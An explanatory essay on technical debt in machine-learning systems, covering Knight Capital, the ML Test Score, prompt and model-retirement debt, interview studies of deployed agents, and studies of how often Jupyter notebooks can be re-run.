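Sculley and colleagues illustrate the danger of old code branches with Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost $465 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They write that obsolete experimental code apparently caused the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives a detailed account and puts the loss at more than $460 million.

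Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, once had a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

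On 1 August, orders that reached that server started Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer registered completed orders. Before the market opened, Knight's staff received 97 automatic e-mails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which started Power Peg there too. The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

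The case is weak evidence about machine learning, because the router was not a learned model and Power Peg was a retired feature, not an experiment. It does show how much damage unused code behind a switch can do. The SEC also emphasized missing safeguards, finding that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the loss and that Knight had no automatic control to stop the router once the firm's exposure passed a set limit.

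### A checklist for paying the debt down

Three years after the workshop paper, some of the same engineers proposed a way to measure progress in *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017). The paper lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals.

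If the insurer's analyst wrote up a comparison of the model with paying every claim, the insurer would earn half a point for model development, because one test is whether a simpler method would do as well. But the insurer has never practised going back to an earlier model or tested its pipeline from end to end, so it has no points for infrastructure and its final score is 0. Breck and colleagues describe a system with that score as "more of a research project than a productionized system". Seven automatic monitoring tests would not raise the score unless the insurer also earned points for infrastructure. A system needs more than five points in every group to score above 5, the top band.

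Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that at most 80% of them carried out any given test. One team discovered that the thousand-line file that computed all its model's inputs had no tests. Another had no way to notice if its worldwide service was giving bad results in a single country.

The test that Breck and colleagues consider perhaps the most important was among the least used. It checks that a feature has the same value in training and in live use. At the insurer, the notebook might count a customer's claims over the past year from the complete archive, while the nightly script counts only those that clerks have already entered. The model then receives lower counts in live use than it did in training. Breck and colleagues report that such mismatches had caused production problems for many teams.

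The checklist would also have helped the travel team, because one of its monitoring tests requires a team to follow announcements from every system it depends on and to tell the owners of those systems that it uses their data.

Counting tests measures effort. Breck and colleagues found that the scores agreed with people's general impressions of several Google systems, but they don't report whether systems with high scores fail less often or take less work to maintain. Every test also earns the same points, however much it matters to the system.

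### How strong the argument is

Sculley and colleagues explain convincingly how each of these problems can arise, but they don't show how common the problems are or how much they cost. They say the paper draws on daily experience and "accumulated folk wisdom" at Google, and the engineer Matthew McAteer, who has also worked there, calls it an opinion piece in *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt* (2020). Google had mature systems running dozens or hundreds of models at once, whereas an insurer with one model retrained every year has far fewer opportunities for undeclared consumers and feedback loops.

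"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also acknowledges that technical debt has no strict metric, and warns that a team's speed is not evidence of low debt because the full effects appear only over time. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, since any fast and reliable team might have debt whose effects have not appeared yet.

The paper also doesn't compare machine learning with doing without it. Soon after the workshop, Zachary Lipton raised this in KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems*. He pointed out that a programmer who takes a shortcut usually had a cleaner option, but many problems that machine learning can solve have no other solution, so a team may have to accept the maintenance cost or abandon the task. The insurer could go back to having handlers read every claim, but if its model pays 600 claims a day and a handler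 needs five minutes for each, the model saves 50 hours of work a day, which would cover a lot of maintenance.

McAteer thinks parts of the paper have aged. Engineers now have tools for tracking versions of data that they lacked in 2015, but he thinks the shortage of agreed building blocks for machine-learning code has become much worse. The paper has still had a lot of influence. According to *Technical Debt*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, many people regard it as a main motivation for MLOps, the movement to run machine learning with the discipline of ordinary software operations.

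Some technical debt never needs to be repaid. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) considers debt a problem only if somebody plans to change the affected part, and the programmer Martin Fowler, in his article *Technical Debt*, advises leaving messy code alone if it is stable. Suppose that rebuilding the insurer's data preparation takes 30 days and that working around the mess takes 2 days a month. Rebuilding saves time only if the system lasts longer than 30/2 = 15 months, so a company that expects to replace the system within a year should keep working around the mess.

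This objection is weaker for a learned model than for, say, a payroll program. The payroll code can stay as it is until the tax rules change, and those changes are announced. An insurer's claims model becomes less accurate as hospitals change their billing, so the insurer has to retrain it through the messy pipeline even if it hadn't planned to.

The technical debt metaphor is also loose. Lipton remarked that people apply "compounding interest" to software more poetically than precisely. Unlike a borrower, who knows the sum and the interest rate, a team that skips a test doesn't know how much work it is putting off or how quickly that work will grow. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016) reports complaints that people have weakened the term by using it for any obstacle in software.

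People can use "debt" in that loose sense to condemn almost any decision. The textbook chapter even counts it as debt to use machine learning where a simple rule would do. A manager can also use the term to excuse any omission by calling it a loan. Fowler replies that the loan is usually a bad one, because neglected code slows down the features the team was hurrying to deliver.

*Quantifying Technical Debt* (2023) quotes a narrower definition that software researchers agreed on at a seminar in 2016. It limits debt to shortcuts that make later changes more costly or impossible, and counts only their effects on a system's internal qualities, mainly how easy it is to maintain and develop. By that definition, the travel team's 60 extra wrong payments are a failure, and the debt is the unrecorded link between the two teams. The distinction matters for reliability because a badly organised system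 may work well for years, while a well-organised one may pay the wrong claims.

The textbook chapter adds Fowler's distinctions between deliberate and inadvertent technical debt, and between prudent and reckless debt. Its example of prudent debt is a company that launches delivery robots with poor navigation and pays people to steer them remotely in difficult spots. The insurer could similarly have launched its rough model with a handler approving every payment. Launching without the handler and without noticing the deleted rows was both inadvertent and reckless.

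### Prompts and rented models

Suppose the insurer now replaces its formula with a language model that it rents from another company. It prompts the model to read each claim and answer "pay" or "check". The insurer no longer has weights to retrain, and it needs much less code to turn forms into numbers. But its prompt is entangled with a model that the other company controls.

In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) apply several of the Google engineers' categories to agents. They call the agent equivalent of a chain of correcting models a "prompt cascade". For example, the insurer's staff add a sentence about physiotherapy bills to the prompt, then an exception for children, then a reminder about the format of the answer. Each addition can change the answers on unrelated claims, and eventually nobody dares to delete a line. Hydari and colleagues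 recommend moving fixed rules from the prompt into ordinary code, as the insurer already does with its €2,000 limit.

One of them also observed a workflow at an insurance company that ran separate agents for car, home and life policies one after another. Each agent added delay, each handover could fail, and changing one step could mean rechecking the whole chain. They compare the workflow to a pipeline jungle and suggest running the agents in parallel.

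Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, explains why teams tolerate this. Prompts seem to need no documentation because they are in plain language, yet nobody remembers why a particular warning is in capitals. Unlike testing ordinary code, testing prompts also costs money every time. If the insurer tries 500 claims five times each, with four model calls per run, checking a single edit takes 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 calls. People read two or three answers instead because that is nearly free.

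*PromptDebt* (2025) found that prompts are the most common subject of the debt specific to language models that developers acknowledge in their code. Dingler argues that most prompt debt goes unacknowledged, because a team with no specification and no tests cannot notice it. Dingler gives no count and presents the explanation from cost as a hypothesis that still needs testing, so the argument has the same gap as Google's.

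There is better evidence on what happens when the model behind a prompt changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judged whether documents answered search queries. When newer versions replaced older ones in six families of models and the prompts stayed the same, a substantial number of correct judgements became wrong. Small updates were generally less disruptive than major ones, but in nearly every family a prompt built around a detailed rubric led to many more of these errors than a simpler prompt. The insurer's claim scores shifted in much the same way after retraining, but the insurer could have known about the retraining.

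A provider can also withdraw a model. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. This undermines the advice to leave a stable system alone, because the provider decides when the system must change. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects moved to replacement models. In 14 of 180 genuine moves, the old model's withdrawal had caused a silent failure, in which the program hid the error and kept running. For example, one program for identifying dogs answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

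Hydari and colleagues use "stochastic tax" for the recurring cost of keeping an unpredictable system within bounds. Unlike technical debt, this cost remains even when the design is good. They add up the costs of checking, monitoring, retries, handing cases to people and other such work, then divide by the number of completed transactions. If an insurer spends €400 a day on this work and completes 1,000 claims, the tax is €0.40 a claim. If the tax rose to €0.70 at the same volume, that would be a reason to look for debt, though harder claims or a changed model could also explain it.

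Teams can reduce the work of changing models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it and running a set of test cases after every update. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time. Tursio then built a set of tests to find which prompts had stopped working, which cut later moves to a couple of weeks. At that speed, a team can keep up with a model being retired every 12 to 18 months, but a team without such tests has to work out each time what its prompts were supposed to do.

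## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

The Google engineers wrote from experience at a single company, but other researchers have since asked people at many companies what they change when a prototype goes into production. Shome and colleagues interviewed 13 European practitioners between December 2024 and March 2025, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees had a median of four years' experience, and all had worked on a model that served end users.

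The lead researcher read the transcripts several times, labelled each passage that described a change, and merged similar labels until 23 engineering changes remained. These changes fall into five themes: restructuring code, building data pipelines, testing, automating the pipeline, and monitoring it. The transcripts also yielded 20 quality attributes that practitioners were trying to improve, such as portability, and seven trade-offs in which improving one thing made another worse.

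Only the first of the five themes is about tidying. Many of the changes in the other four add something the notebook never contained, because a person had been supplying it.

### Paying off oversight debt

The insurer's analyst runs a notebook cell, checks the table or chart beneath it, and decides whether to go on. The file doesn't include these checks, so they are lost when an engineer copies the cells into a nightly script. Shome and colleagues call this oversight debt, and they match several of the 23 changes to the habits those changes replace. The last column applies them to the insurer.

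| What a person does in the notebook | What engineers build instead | The insurer's nightly run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks at the data after each cell | Snapshots, which are saved copies of the data after each stage | A copy of the claims before and after the clean-up step |
| Scans a table for odd or missing values | Data checks on value ranges, columns and gaps | No negative amounts, and at most 3% of diagnosis codes missing |
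| Decides whether to carry on | Guardrails that stop the run when a condition fails | The run stops if any claim has reached neither the payment system nor a handler |
| Reads the results printed under the cell | Logs, which are stored records that feed a dashboard | Nightly counts of claims read, deleted, paid and sent to handlers |

Engineers can't build these substitutes by going through the notebook cell by cell. Suppose the analyst remembers that one claim in fifty had no diagnosis code, and so sets the limit for missing codes at 3%. The live data is also missing 2% of its codes, so the check passes every night while the script loses 20 claims a day. The guardrail in the table catches the loss because somebody asked what must be true of live claims and saw that every one must be accounted for.

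Practitioners described similar guardrails. One deliberately breaks the pipeline when data fails a quality test, to keep wrong figures out of reports. Another checks dates and features before an expensive run begins, and a third stops training when the model's error hasn't fallen for three rounds in a row.

A person can notice that a chart looks odd without first defining "odd", but monitoring software needs limits set in advance, and practitioners find these hard to choose. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, who typically put alarms on every input and output of a model. If a model has 50 inputs and outputs, and each alarm independently goes off wrongly on one day in 100, there will be at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40% of days. One engineer interviewed ignored most alerts and estimated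 that 90% of them needed no immediate action.

Shome and colleagues argue that the notebook format itself creates oversight debt, so even a clean notebook carries it. Attributing the debt to the format seems too narrow. Someone who runs a plain script by hand and reads the output supplies the same checks, so the debt arises whenever a person's attention is part of the process. Shome and colleagues also say that removing the debt is often a larger job than restructuring the code. That is plausible, but they didn't record working hours, so a company couldn't use the study to plan a budget.

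### Speed, duplicate files and a query nobody mentioned

The habits that make a notebook quick to work in also make it slow to convert into production code. An engineer has to split one long sequence of code into functions, replace charts with logs, move file locations into a settings file, and turn values that earlier cells left in memory into explicit inputs. Shome and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable because nobody knows early on whether the prototype will ship, the same uncertainty as in the break-even calculation.

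Few companies publish how often their prototypes ship. Lorica (2026) reports in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that 88% of AI proofs of concept at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie had never come into wide use. At the insurer's costs, a 12% chance of wide use would justify leaving the code rough. But a proof of concept that never spreads may still have a few regular users, who rely on the rough version as their production system.

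Shankar and colleagues argue that figures like this are no cause for alarm, because engineers have to try many models to find a few good ones and lose little if they drop the bad ones early. Several of their interviewees tested new models in a "shadow" stage, where the models made predictions on live data that users didn't see. Shankar and colleagues also found that engineers generally reviewed changes to production code but not experimental code. Some saw little value in reviewing even production code, and one thought reviewers might catch only minor errors.

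One of those engineers had come to believe that model developers skip good software practice because it conflicts with fast exploration, and that laziness has little to do with it. This fits Shome and colleagues' argument, but in both studies the shortcuts are explained mostly by people who take them. Engineers who inherit and maintain the code might judge the shortcuts more harshly.

After the conversion, some practitioners still want the notebook, because tables are easier to inspect there than in the programs engineers use for scripts. Two interviewees were frustrated by having to keep two versions of the same file, a notebook for investigating problems and a script for the live service. A change to one is not automatically made to the other. For example, the insurer's analyst, looking into a complaint, might correct how the notebook counts a customer's past claims but forget to correct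 the script. If the notebook now scores the disputed claim at 0.93 and the script had scored it at 0.88, the analyst would tell the customer that the system approved the claim, although it had fallen short of the 0.9 threshold and gone to a handler.

Shome and colleagues recommend tools such as nbdev, which generates the script from the notebook and so leaves one version to maintain. They note, however, that researchers have yet to test how well such tools work in practice. Some of the engineers in the 2022 study instead ran notebooks in production. One put each stage of the pipeline in its own notebook and could then rerun only the stage that had failed. Another, whose company gave up the practice, had spent a day and a half on a fault caused by somebody running a notebook with the wrong inputs.

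Another problem was communication between teams. One practitioner told Shome and colleagues that developers had chosen not to tell the operations team about certain decisions, to save time on coordination. Someone then changed a query that fetched data for the pipeline. The pipeline kept running without an error message while the model's results got worse and fed into business decisions. The practitioner said this could have been disastrous, "close to millions of euros in damages". The company later added alerts that detect such discrepancies immediately.

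This is one person's recollection, with no company named and no calculation to support the sum. The mechanism is credible, though, because it also appears in the example of the travel team, whose wrong payments doubled after another team corrected its data. Shome and colleagues describe the episode as a trade-off between the effort of communicating and correct results. Telling the operations team about this change would have taken minutes. But the developers presumably made many harmless changes too and couldn't easily tell which one mattered, so an automatic alert is more dependable than a promise to communicate.

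Some teams can't eliminate all of their oversight debt. One practitioner worked with client data so sensitive that the team could store none of it, which rules out many snapshots and logs. The team had to rely on users' feedback to learn how well the model was performing. The insurer might face the same restriction because its claims contain diagnoses.

### Agents that wait for a person

Many teams that build agents have postponed the problem by keeping a person involved. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied such teams from April to November 2025. They interviewed the developers of 20 systems and ran an online survey with 306 valid responses. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or being piloted. Six of the 20 interviewed teams were also still running pilots, so "deployed" includes some systems that had not fully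 launched.

Four of their findings are now commonly used to summarize how companies build agents. The findings don't all come from the same group of people, because survey questions were optional and two of the figures are from the interviews.

| Finding | Share | Who answered | 95% range for a random sample of that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents | 56–79% |
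| The team prompts an off-the-shelf model without training it further | 70% | 20 interviewed teams | 48–85% |
| People judge the agent's results | 74% | 31 survey respondents | 57–86% |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams | 53–89% |

The real uncertainty is wider than the last column suggests, since neither sample was random.

One of the 20 systems helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each task but can't change the order or add a new goal. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a fixed workflow of this kind. Research prototypes in the survey ran for many more steps, which may mean that teams limit their agents' autonomy before launch. But Pan and colleagues didn't follow individual systems over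 time, so the prototypes may be different projects.

Asked to rank their difficulties, 38% of respondents put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Their agents were running nonetheless, which Pan and colleagues attribute to limits on what the agents may do. Six teams allowed their agents only to read data, and three confined them to a copy of the live system. One agent that diagnoses faults in online services writes a report and proposes a fix, but an engineer carries out the fix. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who can catch errors before customers see them.

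Under the definition of reliability used for agents, these measures keep failures bounded but don't make the agent more consistent. They also let a team give a prototype a smaller job instead of launching it as it is or rebuilding it. The insurer could have used its first model to sort claims for handlers without letting it pay any.

Some companies keep agents that work in trials out of daily use. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in their own software development. Four of the companies had experiments that went beyond what they had built into their daily work. One of the four, in a safety-regulated industry, had several agents that broke malfunctions down into scenarios and rated their severity. Its safety work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and nobody could supply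 them for a system whose answers vary. The agents therefore stayed an experiment, with a person responsible for the final evaluation.

Human review is a recurring expense, whereas most of the expense of a data check comes from building it. If an agent drafts decisions on the insurer's 1,000 daily claims and a handler needs two minutes to review each, reviewing takes 33 hours a day. That is less than the 83 hours needed to read every claim at five minutes each, but it still doubles when the number of claims doubles. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that companies trusted human review as a check, but that it also delayed wider use. Reviewers with a growing workload may also check less carefully, which weakens the safeguard even if the software stays the same.

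### Old models beside new ones

Pan and colleagues found that some teams run an old model alongside its replacement. A team develops its prompts, surrounding software and tests by observing how one particular model behaves. Suppose the insurer's rented model often overlooked policy exclusions, so the staff added a stern warning about them to the prompt. A newer model checks exclusions without the warning, and including it makes the model too cautious, so it sends routine physiotherapy claims to handlers. The insurer can move dental claims to the new model, where its tests show an improvement, and keep physiotherapy claims on the old one until somebody rewrites the prompt. Until then, it has to run and monitor both models.

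Pan and colleagues conclude that a more capable model doesn't guarantee a better agent. However, they name only one team that ran old models for that reason, and teams also combine models to save money or to handle speech. Running old models for that reason may therefore be less common than its prominence in the study suggests.

The same problem helps explain why 14 of the 20 teams didn't train a model further on their own data. Extra training ties a company more closely to one model, and the company has to redo the work when the provider replaces that model. Two teams also said that off-the-shelf models already did what they needed.

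One company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues wanted old versions for a different reason. It had to be able to reproduce earlier results, so it needed any outside supplier to guarantee that the model that produced them would stay available.

In 2022, engineers were already keeping old models as backups. If a new version failed, they switched back to an older or simpler model until someone fixed the new one. They had trained these models themselves, so they could keep them for as long as they liked. A company that rents its model can use an old version only until the provider withdraws it, so the company eventually has to rewrite its prompt.

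### How teams decide that a system works

Pan and colleagues define a formal benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected answers. The 15 teams without one tested their agents using user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which two groups of users receive different versions and the team compares the results. Of the five teams with a benchmark, one had experts write the answers from scratch, and four assembled theirs from material such as logs and support tickets.

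The teams gave practical reasons for working without benchmarks. Fields such as insurance have little public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. Teams that adapt an agent to each client would need a new set of tasks every time. Code is easier to check, because programmers can run what an agent writes and see whether it passes its tests. The team with the insurance-approval agent learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

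In Pan and colleagues' survey, 23 of 31 respondents (74%) used human judgement to evaluate their deployed agents. The paper says that these agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several answers, so the figure doesn't show how much weight they gave it. Sixteen of the 31 also had a language model grade the results. All the interviewed teams that used a grading model combined it with human review. In two of them, experts checked every answer that the model graded with low confidence and a random sample of those it graded with high confidence.

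Start-ups test their products less. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed companies linked to a start-up accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 of the 50 invited companies replied. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Nine relied on a small set of good examples inspected by hand. Three had structured test data with an automated pipeline, and six fed the results of A/B tests back into development.

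The figure of 11.1% makes the situation look slightly worse than it is. Companies placed themselves on a five-level scale with A/B testing at the top, and the six at that level probably had automated tests too. If so, a third of the companies had at least an automated pipeline. Eight of the 27 were still working on a proof of concept or running an internal pilot, so some of those without criteria may have had no customers yet. Lu and colleagues also used the survey to justify a benchmark they had built, which gave them a reason to emphasise the gap.

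Their other answers still suggest that the gap is real. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. When Lu and colleagues asked companies how confident they were that a new model or an edited prompt had improved the product, 17 reported low confidence and two reported none.

A possible explanation is that the available automatic tests don't measure what matters. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, lists ten ways practitioners evaluate products built on language models and quotes the verdict that automated tests of whole systems are often "bordering on useless". Some of these tests count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. By that measure, "We will not pay this claim" is very close to "We will pay this claim", because they differ by only one word.

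Twelve participants in the same study began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system out informally to see how it behaved. Only three could explain with any clarity what they did. This oversight debt is harder to fix than the analyst's, because an engineer can ask the analyst what a healthy chart looks like and write a test for it, but can't automate a check that nobody can describe. Pan and colleagues saw teams in several fields partly solve this by agreeing on a small set of questions with correct answers and having experts extend it with cases from users.

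### What has changed since 2020

Older interview studies dealt mainly with models that companies trained themselves, and their participants worried most about data. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa between May and July 2020. The participants built systems for uses such as cancer detection and road safety. The study introduced the term "data cascade" for a fault in the data whose harmful effects build up later in the project. In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on images with small specks of dust. The slowest cascades took two to three years to appear.

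Sambasivan and colleagues report that 92% of participants had experienced at least one cascade. They counted the people who described one in transcripts of interviews about data problems, so the figure measures how many practitioners remembered a cascade, not what share of projects fail. Their account of the causes agrees with the explanation based on credit. Participants said that publications about models led to jobs, while work on data went unnoticed. Clients expected magic, and some practitioners responded by tuning a model to score well in the client's demonstration.

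Companies that rent a language model leave much of the work on training data to the provider. They still need test data, and the two teams that spent months preparing it for their agents were doing work that practitioners in 2020 said nobody wanted. Renting a model doesn't make live inputs cleaner. A blurred scan of a hospital bill can mislead a rented model, just as dust misled the eye-disease models.

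Companies that use someone else's model also can't retrain it when the data drifts. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed dealt with drift by retraining on recent data, some every hour and others every few months. One retrained daily and had never had to deal with a model going stale. A company that prompts a provider's model can change the prompt or the documents it supplies, but the weights stay the same until the provider changes them.

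Ten of the 18 engineers in the 2022 study regularly added live failures to their test data, while only five of the 20 agent teams had a benchmark. The studies asked different people about different systems, so this difference does not necessarily mean that testing has got worse. An engineer whose system recommends products finds out within seconds whether a customer clicked and can turn each failure into a test case, while a team whose agent writes long reports has to find an expert to read them.

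Late feedback is a persistent problem. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that the correct answers arrived at least two weeks after the predictions, if they came at all. The insurance-approval team described much the same problem three or four years later.

Practice has probably also changed since 2025. When interviewed, half of the 20 agent teams said they were using models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. In November 2026 Lorica described DBS Bank using chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people still responsible for the final analysis. The 10-step limit may therefore be out of date, but the practice of leaving the decision to a person seems to have lasted.

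A team member at the ride-hailing company Lyft told Lorica that scripting every step stops agents from handling situations the developers hadn't foreseen. Lyft passes fraud and safety cases to people but doesn't dictate how an agent handles the rest. It has also made evaluation a shared service for its teams, which removes one reason for leaving tests out. Lorica warns that most published results on current deployments come from vendors or the companies themselves, so they are weaker evidence than the academic interviews.

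### Who answered, and what they could know

The researchers in these studies mostly found participants through their own contacts, social media and professional events, since no register of people who run machine-learning systems exists. Their percentages therefore depend heavily on whom they reached. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 61% of respondents with deployed agents used a ready-made framework, a software kit for building agents. The same researchers interviewed 20 teams in the same year, and 85% of those teams had written their own software instead.

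Interviewers often stop when new conversations raise no new themes, a point called saturation. Shome and colleagues reached it in their last two interviews. Shankar and colleagues reached it by the 16th of 18, according to a later version of their study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). Saturation suggests that a study has found the common problems, but it may still have missed rare ones. If one practitioner in ten has met a certain problem, there is about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) that none of 13 randomly chosen interviewees has met it. Friends of friends tend to work in similar companies, which makes missing a problem more likely.

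Successful systems are also over-represented. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose deployed agents because they wanted to learn what works. But if 68% of abandoned agents had also stopped for a person within 10 steps, the same share as in the deployed sample, the limit would not be associated with survival. A study needs to compare systems that lasted with those that failed, and developers of failed systems are less likely to attend a meeting about agents in production. Pan and colleagues caution against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is, but people who quote the 68% alone leave this out.

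Researchers can correct some misunderstandings by showing participants their interpretations, as *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) did with developers of coding agents, but this doesn't reveal problems that the participants don't know about. None of these studies inspected the systems that people described, though Pan and colleagues say that they are now working on direct audits. In the first weeks after the launch, the insurer's analyst would have told an interviewer that it had gone smoothly, because the script was running every night and nobody had noticed that it was deleting 20 claims a day.

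## What code repositories and notebooks show

Code can reveal mistakes that its author could not have described in an interview, such as the line in the insurance analyst's notebook that deleted claims. Some researchers therefore study code instead of asking people about it. They download thousands of projects from GitHub and measure the same thing in each. They may re-run notebooks on a clean computer and compare the results with those the author saved, or count the comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores) in which developers admit to a shortcut. Researchers can then compare groups, such as machine-learning projects and other software.

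Samples of code repositories and notebooks are far larger than any interview study's, and the results don't depend on anyone's memory. But researchers who download a file usually don't know what its author wanted it for or whether anyone still uses it.

### Running other people's notebooks

A Jupyter notebook saves its results with its code and numbers the cells in the order the author ran them, so someone else can try to repeat the run. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues reported trying this with 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub. For each one, they installed the libraries the project listed or, if it had no list, a standard bundle of scientific libraries. They then ran the cells in numbered order, with a five-minute limit. About 24% of the notebooks finished without an error, and only 4% also reproduced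 the saved results.

Notebooks that support published science also often fail to run. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried 15,817 notebooks from articles in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. They could not install the libraries for 5,429 of them. Of the other 10,388 notebooks, 1,203 ran without an error and 879 gave identical results.

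Popular notebooks don't do much better. In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) sampled 42,546 notebooks from projects with at least four GitHub stars. About 18% ran, though the researchers didn't check the results.

Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, retested 443 of the biomedical notebooks with a more thorough method. They used each notebook's code to work out which libraries it needed, then ran the notebooks in containers, which package a program with its libraries. Even so, only 59 notebooks ran without an error, and only 15 matched every saved result.

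| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without an error | Gave the same results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pimentel and colleagues, all of GitHub | 863,878 | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Samuel and Mietchen, biomedical papers | 15,817 | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, popular projects | 42,546 | 18.5% | not measured |
| Samuel and colleagues, biomedical papers, in containers | 443 | 13.3% | 3.4% |

The rows don't show a trend over time, because the samples and methods differ. The 443 notebooks weren't a random sample, since most of their projects were the first 100 in the order of the earlier run. Samuel and colleagues report a "success rate" of 71.5% for projects without a list of libraries, which is hard to reconcile with 59 error-free notebooks out of 443.

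### Why most of them stop

In all four studies, the most common obstacle was a library that the notebook needed and the new computer lacked. Projects can list the libraries they need, but Pimentel and colleagues could not install the listed libraries for 63% of the notebooks that came with a list. Missing libraries also stopped 45% of the notebooks from projects with a list, compared with 31% of those without one, probably because the notebooks without a list were run with a large standard bundle of libraries. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found that 39% of conference repositories had such a list, but a stranger could probably run fewer than that.

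Machine learning may make this problem slightly worse. *Do Code Quality and Style Issues Differ Across (Non-)Machine Learning Notebooks?* (Siddik and Bezemer, 2023) compared Kaggle notebooks and found that problems with packages and imports were more common in machine-learning notebooks than in others.

Missing data files stopped another 13% of the notebooks in the 2019 study. Data is often left out for good reason, since it may be too large or too private to publish. If the insurer's analyst put the notebook on GitHub, she would have to leave out the claims data, and the notebook would count as a failure.

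The format's critics worry more about hidden state. Suppose the analyst sets the threshold in one cell, runs it and then deletes the cell. The value stays in memory, so the notebook keeps working until somebody runs it in a new session, where it fails because the threshold has no value. Such errors ended 15% of the runs in 2019 but affected only about 1% of the popular notebooks in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues think the rate is lower because people maintain popular notebooks better. The difference may also come from the method. Nguyen and colleagues ran the cells from top to bottom, whereas Pimentel and colleagues followed the author's numbering and acknowledged that this could cause such errors.

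Nguyen and colleagues argue that a missing file doesn't make a notebook broken. They sorted the 34,659 failures by error type and judged that only 21.3% needed changes to the code. They say the rest would probably run in a suitable environment. To test this, they had a language model, Llama 3, find missing libraries and generate missing data. In one case, a made-up customer file was enough to get all 24 cells of a tutorial to run.

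However, automatic repair got only 5.4% of the failed notebooks to run completely. Newer models would probably repair more, but the 21.3% is still likely to be too low, because a notebook stops at its first error and later code may contain others. Running a notebook on invented data also tests only whether the code runs, not whether the author's result was right.

Coursework explains some of the failures in the 2019 study. About 22% of its notebooks contained words such as "homework" or "assignment", and students rarely write exercises for others to re-run. But coursework can't be the main explanation, because popular notebooks ran even less often. Notebooks also aren't clearly worse than other research code. Pimentel and colleagues compare their 24.1% success rate with the 24.9% of software from computer systems research that Collberg and colleagues got to work in an earlier study.

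When a company turns a notebook into a live service, a missing library is easy to fix, because the program soon stops and an engineer installs the library. A notebook that runs to the end but gives a different answer is more dangerous. This happened to 83% of the notebooks that ran in the 2019 study and 27% of those in Samuel and Mietchen's. Some of these differences are harmless, such as a printed date. In about a quarter of their 443 notebooks, Samuel and colleagues found code that depends on random numbers, the clock or the computer's settings. The studies don't separate harmless differences from wrong answers, so neither percentage measures how often a working notebook gives its user a wrong answer.

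Re-running a notebook also can't detect an error that occurs on every run. If the insurer gave an outsider its notebook, data and a correct list of libraries, the outsider would get exactly the analyst's results, with the same one claim in fifty deleted.

Publishing a notebook is still worthwhile. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper published with a notebook. Other researchers repeated the calculation and found an error, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. Without the notebook, the error would have been much harder to find.

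### Counting admitted shortcuts

Software researchers use the term *self-admitted technical debt* for shortcuts that developers acknowledge in code comments such as "TODO: fix this properly". A detector, a program trained on comments that people have labelled, flags the comments in a project that admit a shortcut. The share of comments it flags is the *density* of admitted debt, so a project with 80 flagged comments out of 2,000 has a density of 4%.

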